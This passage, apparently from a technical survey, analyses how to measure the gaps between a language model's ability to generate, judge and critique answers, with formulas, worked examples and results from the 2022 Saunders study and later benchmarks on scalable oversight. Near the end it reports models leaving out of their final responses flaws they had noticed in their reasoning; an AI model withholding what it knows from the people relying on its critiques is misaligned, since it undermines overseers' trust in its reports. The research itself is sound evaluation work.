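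Judges accepted correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggest that a judge may solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the given one. On a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it may reject a correct answer for being different. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but on hard mathematics problems even the strongest levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65.

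The strength of the generator mainly affected f, the share of wrong answers accepted, and this can lower the accuracy gap as the generator improves. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B had an f of 32% with a weak generator and 83% with a strong one. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers from both, and the generators are right 50% and 90% of the time. The accuracy gap is then +0.315 with the weak generator and −0.028 with the strong one. If f had stayed at 32%, the gap with the strong generator would have been +0.023, so the harder mistakes are enough to change the sign.

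## Scoring critique by turning it into a choice between answers

An experimenter can check a verdict against an answer key, but not a critique, because two critiques of the same summary may name different flaws and both be correct. Saunders and colleagues therefore score critique the same way as discrimination, by the quality of the answers it helps to choose.

### From two critiques to one answer

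The generator writes a critique of each of its two answers. A human or a program then checks whether each critique is valid and, for summaries, rates how severe the flaw is. An invalid critique counts as the least damaging. The experimenter keeps the answer with the less damaging critique, or picks one at random if they tie, and C is the average grade of the answers kept. Suppose the critique of the first summary is that it leaves out the video game, which is true, and the critique of the second is that the story has no king, which is false. The rater rejects the second critique, so the experimenter keeps the second summary.

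The experimenters make the model criticise even perfect answers by asking in the prompt whether there are any critiques and filling in "Yes" before the model continues. A perfect answer therefore always gets an invalid critique, and how it is judged depends on whether the rater notices that the critique is invalid. In the artificial exercises, a program acts as the rater and checks only whether the critique is valid.

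### Five versions of C

Saunders and colleagues chose this definition because it was convenient to measure, and they also tried four others. Three of these use the model's helpfulness score, which is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether a critique is valid and helpful.

| Version | Critiques per answer | What decides between the answers | What the model borrows from the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
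| C | 1 | A human's rating of the critique | A check on one critique |
| C8 | 8 | A human's rating of the critique with the highest helpfulness score | A check on one critique, which the model picked |
| Ch8 | 8 | A human's rating of the most damaging critique | A check on all eight, and the choice of the worst |
| Cm | 1 | The critique's helpfulness score | Nothing |
| Cm8 | 8 | The highest helpfulness score among the eight | Nothing |

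In the last two versions, the model keeps the answer whose critique it rates less helpful. These versions are the closest counterparts to D, which also involves no human in the choice. But a helpfulness score does not measure severity, so a correct complaint about a misspelt word may score higher than a slightly doubtful one about a missing setting. The researchers would have preferred a model that predicts severity, but they had not trained one.

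### What the rater contributes

For answers that are either right or wrong, the rater's contribution follows from the formula for choosing between two answers. Let h be the probability that the model's critique of a wrong answer is valid. Every critique of a correct answer is invalid, so a reliable rater throws it out. Together, the critic and the rater accept all correct answers (t = 1) and a share 1 − h of the wrong ones (f = 1 − h). This makes t − f equal to h, and

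C = p + p(1 − p)h

Now let the model rate its own critiques, as in Cm. Suppose it still rejects wrong answers at rate h, but also believes some of its invalid critiques and rejects correct answers at rate e. Then

C = p + p(1 − p)(h − e)

In the running example, p = 0.80 and D = 0.856. If h = 0.45 and e = 0.20, C is 0.872 with the rater and 0.840 without it. The CD gap, D − C, changes from −0.016 to +0.016, although the model writes the same critiques in both cases. A reader who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model notices flaws it can't put into words.

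The difference grows if the model writes several critiques and any one of them can condemn an answer. With k independent critiques, the rate h becomes 1 − (1 − h)^k, and e becomes 1 − (1 − e)^k:

| Critiques per answer | C with a reliable rater | CD gap | C without a rater | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | −0.016 | 0.840 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 0.912 | −0.056 | 0.854 | +0.002 |
| 4 | 0.945 | −0.089 | 0.851 | +0.005 |
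| 8 | 0.959 | −0.103 | 0.826 | +0.030 |

With a rater, extra critiques can only help, and C approaches 0.96, the score of a perfect judge. Without a rater, C peaks at 0.855 with three critiques and then falls, because the model finds something wrong with nearly every answer. At eight critiques, it rejects 83% of the correct answers.

Real critiques of the same answer are not independent, so the rater usually helps less than this. Suppose the model describes the flaw in 90% of its critiques of half the wrong answers, and never describes it for the other half. Then h is still 0.45, but eight critiques and a rater give only 0.880 instead of 0.959.

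### Raters who make mistakes

The formula can also allow for an unreliable rater. Suppose the rater accepts a share v of valid critiques and a share u of invalid ones, regardless of whether the answer is right. A correct answer is then rejected with probability u, and a wrong one with probability hv + (1 − h)u. The difference between these is h(v − u), so

C = p + p(1 − p)h(v − u)

The critic's skill, h, is multiplied by the rater's skill, v − u. If the rater accepts critiques at random, C equals G no matter how good the critiques are.

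The same formula applies when the model rates its own critiques. If it accepts all its valid critiques and 20% of the invalid ones, C is 0.858. The earlier value of 0.840 came from assuming that the model rejects wrong answers only for valid reasons. Rejecting some of them for invalid reasons still helps it choose the right answer. The CD gap is then −0.002, so its sign also depends on this assumption.

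C8 falls between the versions with one and eight human checks. If the model picks at random among the critiques it accepts, about 80% of those it picks for wrong answers are valid. With a reliable human rater, C8 is then 0.928, compared with 0.872 for C and 0.959 for Ch8.

### Is the advantage real?

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a human rater lets the model find flaws by "trying out" critiques in which it has little confidence. They argue that checking a critique is much easier for people than finding a flaw, so very large models should learn to predict the human ratings and the effect should be small. If an effect remains, they consider it a real advantage of having a human in the loop.

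This reply works for a system in which people will check the critiques. But if the aim is to measure how much the model can detect but leaves out of its critiques, the rater's help distorts the measurement, because it can hide a positive CD gap.

The reply also assumes that people are good at checking critiques. This is plausible for a sum with one wrong digit, but less clear for summaries. Labellers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons between critiques, no better than on comparisons between answers. In the experiment with deliberately planted flaws, the people who planted them judged only 71% of assisted labellers' critiques valid, and 73% of unassisted labellers'. In the running example, C falls below D if the rater accepts all the valid critiques and more than 22% of the invalid ones.

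C could exceed D even without a rater. The 2022 paper suggests that writing a critique may help a model judge an answer, just as written reasoning helps it solve a problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether judges do better when they write a critique before their verdict. Their judges checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, and the best results in 12 of 16 settings when other models trained on the judges' verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge's verdict. Both judges were fairly small, so stronger models may benefit more from writing the critique first.

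### The share of helpful critiques

When answers are either right or wrong, a reliable rater calls a share h of the critiques of wrong answers helpful. Over all answers, the share of helpful critiques is (1 − p)h, and the GC gap in this case is p times that share. In the running example, the overall share is only 9%, but choosing by these critiques raises accuracy by 7.2 points.

The conversion assumes a reliable rater and questions of equal difficulty. It doesn't work for summaries, where both answers may have real flaws and the choice depends on which flaw is worse. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to mark separately whether a critique was clearly and unambiguously helpful, to check that the critiques weren't merely pedantic. This identifies petty critiques but doesn't rank the serious ones.

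The helpfulness rate on wrong answers also doesn't measure e. A critic that finds fault with 45% of wrong answers and 45% of correct ones has the same h as the critic in the example, but if it had to choose between answers by rating its own critiques, it would do no better than chance.

### F1 against labelled flaws

Many researchers compare critiques with a list of flaws that people have marked in advance. Recall is the share of listed flaws that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its criticisms that match a listed flaw. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

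*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated peer review, shows why both are needed. Reviewer2, an automated system, found 64.4% of the critical flaws in papers, while human reviewers found 31.1%. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. *VeriPhy* (2026) tests critics on 149 video clips with 304 marked flaws. Every clip has at least one flaw, so a critic that flagged everything would have perfect recall. *VeriPhy* therefore also reports how often a flagged flaw matches a real one.

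A list of flaws is rarely complete. Suppose people have marked ten flaws and a critic reports eight. Six are on the list, and the other two are real flaws that everybody missed. The critic's precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67. If the list had included the two extra flaws, its F1 would have been 0.80. This matters in practice because labellers in the 2022 study found flaws in many more summaries when they could see the model's critiques.

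Comparing critiques with human ones may still be better than asking a model whether a critique is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried both methods on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly when asked directly and 92% when it measured the F1 between the critique's main arguments and those of a human critique. The difference is nine critiques, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

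Other researchers use "F1" for different quantities. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, and the critic must also identify the first wrong step. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 of 75.66% for its critic and 78.75% for GPT-4 on CriticBench, a benchmark that scores the verdict at the end of a critique. In the running example, a critic with h = 0.45 and e = 0.20 has a harmonic mean of 0.58 on its verdicts, but an F1 of 0.40 for detecting wrong answers. Using its critiques increases accuracy by 0.04, which neither score measures.

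Scoring the verdict instead of the critique also gives credit for good guesses, so the score is closer to a measure of discrimination (D) than of critique (C). *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people assess critiques from CriticBench. Of these critiques, 81.3% came with a correct verdict, but about a third of those with a correct verdict were of low quality. Another 14.6% of all the critiques were good but had a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of models' correct choices between two answers.

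### Improvement after revision

A critique can also help someone correct an answer. If revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the correct ones, then

gain in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb

In the running example, a critic whose feedback led to 45% of wrong answers being corrected and 10% of correct answers becoming wrong would raise accuracy only from 80% to 81%. Because most answers are already correct, making even a small share of them wrong cancels most of the benefit.

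The gain and the GC gap have the same unit but measure different things. Selection can score at most pass@n, which is 0.96 for two answers in the running example, while revision can score up to 1 because it can produce a new answer.

Some studies count improved and worsened answers separately. In *CriticGen* (2026), revision with Mistral 7B improved 56.7% of answers and worsened 27.4%, while the paper's own critic improved 73.2% and worsened 6.7%. These shares measure how risky a revision is, but not how much better or worse the answers became.

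*RealCritic* makes revision its main test of critique. Tang and colleagues gave models 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, about half of them correct, and asked for a critique and a corrected solution. They call this "closed-loop" evaluation because the critique's score depends on its effect. Their baseline is the 50% of solutions that were correct to begin with, but they also measured how often each model solved the same questions without seeing a solution. This makes a second comparison possible, in percentage points:

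| Model | Accuracy after correction | Minus the given solutions | Minus solving directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 55.8% | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 61.0% | +11.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 58.7% | +8.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.2% | +7.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | +5.1 | −3.5 |
| o1-mini | 65.6% | +15.6 | +6.3 |

All six models improved on the solutions they received, but four would have done better by ignoring those solutions and answering the questions themselves. A model that appeared to critique each solution but actually solved the question from scratch would also get a good critique score. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this.

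When models criticised their own solutions, the average change in accuracy ranged from −5.1 to +3.3 points. Only o1-mini improved, and part of its gain may have little to do with critique. On ARC, a fairly easy science test, its score rose from 68.1% to 87.5% after self-critique. Every other model initially scored at least 86.7%, so o1-mini may have mainly corrected the form of its answers.

### Revising without a critique

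To isolate the value of the critique, an experimenter can ask the same model to revise the same answer without one. In their 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues found that both kinds of revision improved the summaries of large models. Revisions with a critique appeared better only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Picking the best of eight new answers worked about as well as revising with that critique, for a similar amount of computation.

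Merely telling a model that its answer is wrong can raise its score substantially. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback after every wrong answer. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on the science benchmark GPQA when the feedback explained the mistake, and about 86% when it was only "The answer is wrong!" Both kinds of feedback relied on the answer key, so the model was never asked to revise a correct answer. As with the rater in C, part of the gain comes from outside the critic.

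### The effect of the reviser

A revision score also depends on the model that revises the answer, so it can underestimate a good critic. In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback came from a model that had seen the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. On a mathematics competition, the best models still scored 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors by the strongest model tested came from its failure to follow good feedback, not from bad feedback.

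*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) varied the critic and the reviser separately on writing tasks. Replacing a small critic with a larger one while keeping the same reviser raised the critiques' ratings but hardly improved the revised texts on average. The texts improved much more when a larger reviser worked from the same critiques.

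They therefore propose a score based on the original answer, the critique and the revision together. A judge model gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it and whether that aspect of the text improves. This avoids crediting the critic for unrelated improvements, but the score is another model's rating and can't be subtracted from G.

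Another option is to average over several revisers. When Lan and colleagues selected critiques for training, they had four models revise each answer eight times and kept a pair of critiques only if the supposedly better one led to better revisions on average. *EnGRICH* tests its critiques with two models. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one reviser, but the score still measures the critic and revisers together.

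### One critic, two scores

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the same critics both by the revisions their critiques lead to and by how well they perform as judges. Its method, CTRL, trains a critic for computer programs in two stages. The critic first learns to imitate critiques that a model wrote with access to test results. It then gets a reward whenever a revision based on its critique passes the tests.

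The critic and the generator both started from Qwen2.5-Coder. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, in percent. The last column averages the F1 of the critic's verdicts on programs that passed and on programs that failed:

| Critic | Repaired | Broken | Correct after revision | F1 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | n/a | n/a | 7.88 | n/a |
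| Untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 | 68.55 |
| After both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 69.10 |

Imitation raised the judging score by more than seven points but did not improve the revised programs. The second stage raised the share of correct programs by 3.4 points but the judging score by only half a point. An experimenter who used only one of these measures would have missed one of the two improvements.

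The columns for repaired and broken programs explain the difference. Their figures add up only as shares of all programs (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76), although the paper describes them as shares of the initially wrong and initially correct programs. So after imitation, the critic's advice broke 38% of the programs that had worked (3.03 of 7.88 percentage points), compared with 11% after both stages.

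The ranking of critics can also change with the generator. On LiveCodeBench, when Qwen2.5-Coder wrote and revised the programs, 33.2% were correct with the trained critic and 32.1% with the untrained one. When GPT-4o wrote and revised them, the untrained critic did better, with 35.4% correct compared with 33.4% for the trained one.

CTRL's result on JudgeBench, where a judge chooses between two responses, can be put on the scale used for D. The trained critic chose correctly 64.3% of the time. If it is equally accurate on typical pairs of answers to the same question, it would recover about 29% of the headroom with two answers. No human checks the critic's work in this test, so the result is closer to Cm than to C.

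### Training for revision alone

Rewarding successful revisions improved both scores in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, but it does not always do so. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics of mathematics solutions with several rewards based only on the revised answers. Some rewards produced a cautious critic that protected correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. Another produced an aggressive critic that fixed more wrong answers but also made more correct answers wrong. Each critic became better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

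Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic first to give accurate verdicts, then on revisions, while still rewarding accurate verdicts. They report verdict accuracy separately from the accuracy of the revised answers, along with how often revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a correct answer wrong.

### Selection and revision with the same judge

An experimenter can compare the two uses of a judge more directly by having the same model select answers and advise on revisions, and grading the results in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did this with medical and scientific questions. Selecting from four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and selecting from 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of revision with the same judges' advice raised the score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

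These gains are all in one unit, but they don't measure the judges' unaided ability, because the judges could see a list of criteria for a good answer to each question. The final grader also used such a list. To limit how much of the judge's list reached the reviser, Zhang and colleagues had the judge first choose up to three general types of improvement and then write its advice without seeing the list. The choice of improvements still depended on criteria that the generator had not seen.

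## The three gaps computed together in the 2022 study

The definitions of G, D and C come from an experiment in which Saunders and colleagues measured all three on the same models. They fine-tuned five pre-trained models of different ability, training each jointly to write, judge and criticise answers.

The five models were pre-trained on different data, so their sizes were not directly comparable. Saunders and colleagues instead ordered them by how well they predicted the human-written examples used in fine-tuning. Any trend "with model size" in this study may therefore partly reflect other differences between the models.

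### Tasks and settings

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries for it, on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In the gap experiment, people graded the summaries and the critiques.

For the other four tasks, a program checked the answers and the critiques:

| Task | What the generator does | What a valid critique states |
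|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Finds true/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy |
| Alphabetising | Puts a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers several multiple-choice questions about a text | A question with a wrong answer, and the correct answer |

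Saunders and colleagues chose tasks on which a critique is easier to check than an answer. They also adjusted the difficulty so that each task would be hard but possible for most models. They trained each model on 100,000 correct solutions, and then on 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques. The verdicts and critiques were about answers that an earlier version of the same model had generated at temperature 0.

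The researchers measured the gaps mainly with two answers per question (n = 2). On the four artificial tasks, they sampled answers at temperature 1 and critiques at temperature 0. For summaries, they picked a random temperature and used it for both an answer and its critique.

### Results by task

The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all. If a model never produces a correct answer, the judge and the critic have no correct answer to choose.

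The sign of the CD gap, D − C, depended on the task:

| Task | CD gap | Better way to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Positive | Verdict |
| 3-SAT | Positive | Verdict |
| Addition | Negative | Critique |
| RACE | Negative | Critique |
| Alphabetising | Negative, according to the appendix | Critique |

The main text does not give the sign of the gap for alphabetising. The appendix's summary of the main results lists alphabetising, addition and RACE as having negative gaps. A reader who relies on the main text alone would therefore count two negative gaps instead of three.

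For summaries, the GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly with model size, while the CD gap stayed roughly constant. With only five models and noisy human ratings, a modest trend could easily have gone unnoticed. The CD gap may have decreased with size on most of the artificial tasks, but it increased on RACE. Saunders and colleagues describe these trends as inconsistent.

OpenAI's plain-language account reports, with fewer qualifications, that models are better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, and that the difference did not appear to shrink in larger models. This is accurate for summaries but not for addition or RACE.

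### Why the signs differ

Saunders and colleagues attribute the negative gaps to the program that checks the critiques. As the formulas for critique showed, a reliable rater rejects the critic's false objections, which helps the critic but not the judge.

On RACE, choosing by critique did almost as well as a perfect judge. A model criticising a set of answers can pick the one it is least confident in and propose the next most likely option. If the original answer was right, the program rejects the critique and no harm is done. The critic therefore only has to identify where a mistake would be, while the judge has to determine whether there is one.

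Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would become positive if the models had to assess their own critiques. They did not test this, and they had not trained the models used for the artificial tasks to assess critiques.

The 2022 study doesn't specifically explain the positive gap on 3-SAT. It may arise because a formula has many clauses, so a critic that is unsure which one fails is unlikely to name it by luck.

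On summaries, the judge may be able to use clues that a critic can't. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that some labellers write more flawed summaries than others. Models wrote the summaries in the gap experiment, but these models had learnt from the labellers' examples and may have imitated their styles. Any part of the gap that such clues explain does not come from specific flaws that the model detected but left out of its critiques.

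### More answers per question

The GD gap on summaries kept growing when the judge chose from more than two answers, and the gains seemed slightly larger for larger models.

Choosing by critique was less reliable. Four summaries gave better results than two. Eight may have given worse results than four, but the data were noisy. Larger models did not seem to benefit more. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their critique models are not robust judges.

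The way C works should cause some levelling-off. Suppose 40% of summaries are flawless, the critic finds a valid flaw in 45% of the others, and the rater is reliable. C is then 0.508 with two summaries, 0.545 with four and 0.548 with eight. Out of eight summaries, nearly six on average receive an invalid critique and tie for first place, so the choice among them is random. The judge ranks answers by a probability and rarely has ties, so it can keep benefiting from more answers.

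In this simple case, C never falls as n increases. If the fall between four and eight was real, some bad summaries must have been especially unlikely to draw serious criticism.

### More critiques per answer

C also rose when the model wrote eight critiques of each summary and the rater saw only the one the model ranked most helpful (C8). It rose further when the rater saw all eight (Ch8), but still seemed to fall short of D.

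This makes the positive CD gap on summaries more convincing, because the critic scored lower than the judge even with a person's help. But raters' mistakes about critiques could still explain some of the gap, since those mistakes lower C without affecting the judge's choices.

A version with no rater (Cm), in which the model chose by the helpfulness scores of its own critiques, did about as well as C, so the rater's check seems to have added little on summaries. It is unclear whether more critiques helped in this version (Cm8). The paper's text reports no clear benefit, but a figure caption describes an apparent improvement for large models.

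### Honest and misleading summaries

A further test used pairs of summaries that labellers had written, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The researchers therefore knew which summary was better without relying on raters to find the flaws. The largest model had to pick the honest summary, using either its direct verdicts or the helpfulness scores of its own critiques.

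Sampling more critiques and using the highest score improved the second method, but the method never matched the direct verdict and seemed to level off below it. Recognising a labeller's style is unlikely to explain the direct verdict's advantage, since the same labeller wrote both summaries in a pair. The judge could still have detected other differences between honest and deliberately misleading writing.

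Saunders and colleagues ran this test to assess a simple form of debate, in which a person accepts an answer unless a model's critique of it is convincing. The result suggests that, for summaries, training on the outcome of such debates would work less well than training directly on human judgements. They caution that the result may be partly due to the helpfulness score, which doesn't measure severity.

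### Limits of the experiment

Labellers may trust a model's summaries too much, and they may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a sound critique of a bad one.

The task is also easy for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques therefore have little room to help, and the results may not carry over to tasks that people find difficult.

The models learnt only by imitating human examples. Saunders and colleagues note that such models are unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Training a critic with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, might close the gap or widen it.

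### Later measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this three-way comparison on newer models. Saunders and colleagues expected replication to be difficult because the experiment requires large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

OpenAI researchers returned to the CD gap in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained judges to predict whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest judge was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This does not show that the critics were better overall, since it covers only cases in which the judge had failed. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a judge is not enough to bring out a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

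Another of their experiments came closer to measuring C. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair, with access to a model's critiques. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

Kong and colleagues provide the nearest equivalent for recent models. They measured proof writing, verdicts alone, and how often models rejected an invalid proof for a sound reason. On average, the 11 models they tested rejected 57.5% of the invalid proofs, but only 45.2% for a sound reason. About a fifth of the correct rejections were therefore lucky or based on something the model did not explain properly.

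The formulas for choosing between two answers allow a rough conversion to the common scale. A judge recovers a share t − f of the headroom. A critic with a reliable rater recovers a share h, for which the rate of soundly explained rejections can stand in:

| Model | Judge (t − f) | Critic with rater (h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 0.522 | 0.551 | −0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.487 | 0.558 | −0.071 |
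| GPT-5.2 | 0.319 | 0.508 | −0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.343 | 0.350 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.430 | 0.391 | +0.039 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.467 | 0.430 | +0.037 |

Multiplying the difference by p(1 − p) would give the CD gap. It is negative for seven of the 11 models and positive for four. GPT-5.2 has the most negative value because it rejected a third of the valid proofs and so gains most from a rater who overrules false objections.

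These figures are derived rather than reported, and they assume the same error rates on every problem. The 2022 method would make models criticise even the proofs they had accepted, which Kong and colleagues did not do. Doing so could raise h and make the gaps more negative.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) measures answers and critiques on the same scale, the accuracy of the final answer. In its experiments, a critic compares two answers to a multiple-choice question and then gives its own answer. A second critic does the same with two critiques. On school mathematics questions, people's accuracy rose from 66.3% for initial answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. A majority vote of five initial answers, which took about as much effort as the last stage, reached 81.8%.

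Models mostly had difficulty improving their initial answers. On difficult questions, when Qwen2.5-14B saw one correct and one wrong answer, its critique ended with the correct answer 55.5% of the time. A judge with that pairwise accuracy would recover only 11% of the headroom. But the critic could also solve the question from scratch, and the experiment did not measure discrimination (D) separately.

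Other studies measure several skills but don't report them in a common unit. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Xi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 45.7% of problems correctly, or 58.4% after revision with their trained critic. The critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, but converting this to D would require the critic's two error rates. *CriticBench* (2024) compares generation, critique and correction across models. Models that generated better also judged better, but generation was less strongly linked to correction.

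*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly. Yet GPT-5.4, which served as ground truth, agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict in 95.3% of its critiques. The paper takes this as evidence that critique is easier than answering. But the difference between the two figures is not a GC gap, because agreement with a verdict depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers.

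*MMPCBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models leave out flaws they have noticed. It tests whether models that handle both images and text point out flaws in their inputs without being asked. On average, 46% of the problems the models identified in their reasoning were missing from their final responses. The share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GLM-4.6V. The models had already stated these problems in their reasoning, so the omissions do not show that they could not critique the input.

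## Comparing the metrics, choosing one and reporting the result

In the running example, the generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The ways of scoring discrimination give these results for it:

| Measure | Judge's score | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | 0.780 | G (0.800) | −0.020 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | G (0.800) | −0.125 |
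| Best-of-2 | 0.856 | G (0.800) | +0.056 |
| Filtering | 0.872 | G (0.800) | +0.072 |
| Best-of-2, against the ceiling | 0.856 | pass@2 (0.960) | −0.104 |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher could report any of the five numbers as the gap between generation and discrimination, and three of them are negative.

The signs of some gaps also depend on the generator's accuracy, p. With this judge, the accuracy gap is positive if p is below 0.77 and the balanced accuracy gap if p is below 0.675. The best-of-2 and filtering gaps are positive for any p between 0 and 1, while the comparison with pass@2 is always negative.

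### Why gaps appear

A gap between generation and discrimination scores can appear because guessing raises the discrimination score. A judge that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it scores higher than every generator that is right less than half the time, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Easy wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose the experimenter replaces the generator's wrong answers with absurd ones, and the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. Balanced accuracy rises to 0.90, and the gap changes from −0.125 to +0.10. Scoring the judge's choice among the generator's own answers prevents this, because the experimenter doesn't supply the wrong ones.

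If the judge is a different model, a gap can also appear because the judge is better than the generator at answering the questions. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each question, and a second model, the judge, watched the video and chose one. The judge also answered the questions itself without seeing the candidates. The paper calls the difference between the judge's scores for choosing and for answering the selection increment.

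On the TempCompass benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 chose the correct candidate answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. But Muse scored 1.1 points higher when it answered on its own, so the candidates didn't help it, and a user would have done better to ask Muse the questions directly.

### Why gaps vanish

However good the judge is, the GD gap approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, and it is zero if the generator always solves some questions and never solves the others.

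*Selecting or Solving?* found no benefit from selection where the majority vote was already right on more than about 87% of the questions. On VRBench, where the vote scored 91%, selection by Muse lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and selection by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.6. On TempCompass, Muse's advantage over the vote fell from +7.9 points to −0.4 when the vote's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 87.5%. The paper attributes this drop to the vote's higher accuracy. But Muse had also written the candidates for the 87.5% result, so it may have had more trouble recognising its own mistakes.

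How far pass@8 exceeds the vote limits the possible gain but doesn't predict it. On TempCompass, the difference was about 11 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 points above the vote. On MLVU-Test, the difference was about 14 points, but neither Muse nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than the vote.

### Why gaps reverse

A change of baseline can reverse the sign. On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 video questions, the weak model Phi-3.5-Vision chose correctly 51.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.0%. Both chose from the same candidates. Their scores compare with four baselines as follows, in percentage points:

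| Baseline | Phi-3.5-Vision | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers, without candidates | +19.3 | +7.9 |
| Average single sample (55.6%) | −3.8 | +6.4 |
| Majority vote (58.9%) | −7.1 | +3.1 |
| pass@8 (78.8%) | −27.0 | −16.8 |

In the first row, the weaker judge looks better because it answers only 32.5% of the questions correctly on its own, so it has much more room to improve when it sees the candidates. The sign of Jain's result for GPT-5.4-mini depends on the baseline in the same way.

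When one model writes and judges the answers, the selection increment should be close to the GD gap. For Qwen3.5-27B on Video-Holmes, the increment was much larger, at +28.7 points. The model's picks were right 59.0% of the time, only about 3.4 points more than its average sample. Most of the increment comes from a low baseline, because the model scored 27.7% in the run without candidates, half of what it scored as the generator. It saw 48 frames of each video in that run instead of 64, which seems too small a change to explain the difference.

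Scoring verdicts instead of choices can also reverse the sign, as in the opening table, because the two methods penalise mistakes differently. If the judge wrongly rejects two correct answers to a question, that counts as two errors when scoring verdicts but none when scoring choices, since either answer is a good choice.

### Dividing by the headroom

With two answers per question and a fixed p, the share of headroom recovered is 2a − 1. Because this share does not depend on p, it is better than the gap for comparing judges that worked with different generators.

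The division does not remove every effect of difficulty. On a benchmark with easy and hard questions, the result is an average of 2a − 1 over the questions, weighted by p(1 − p). A question that the generator solves half the time counts more than five times as much as one it solves 95% of the time. If the judge is better on some questions than on others, its result can still depend on which generator is used.

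The share of headroom recovered does not show how large the headroom was. Recovering 35% of it adds 5.6 points at p = 0.80 and about a third of a point at p = 0.99. The share also becomes very noisy when the headroom is small. With 500 questions, its standard error is about 8 percentage points at p = 0.80 and about 32 at p = 0.99, even if the headroom is known exactly.

Dividing by the headroom can exaggerate a difference between judges. On VRBench, Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.3 and 1.6 points below the vote, and the headroom between the vote and pass@8 was about 6 points. As shares of that headroom, their results are roughly −54% and −27%, and a reader who saw only these percentages might think the two judges differed greatly. Division can also change a trend. In *Mind the Gap*, the relative gap grew with model size but the absolute gap did not. It is safest to report the gap, the headroom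 and the share together.

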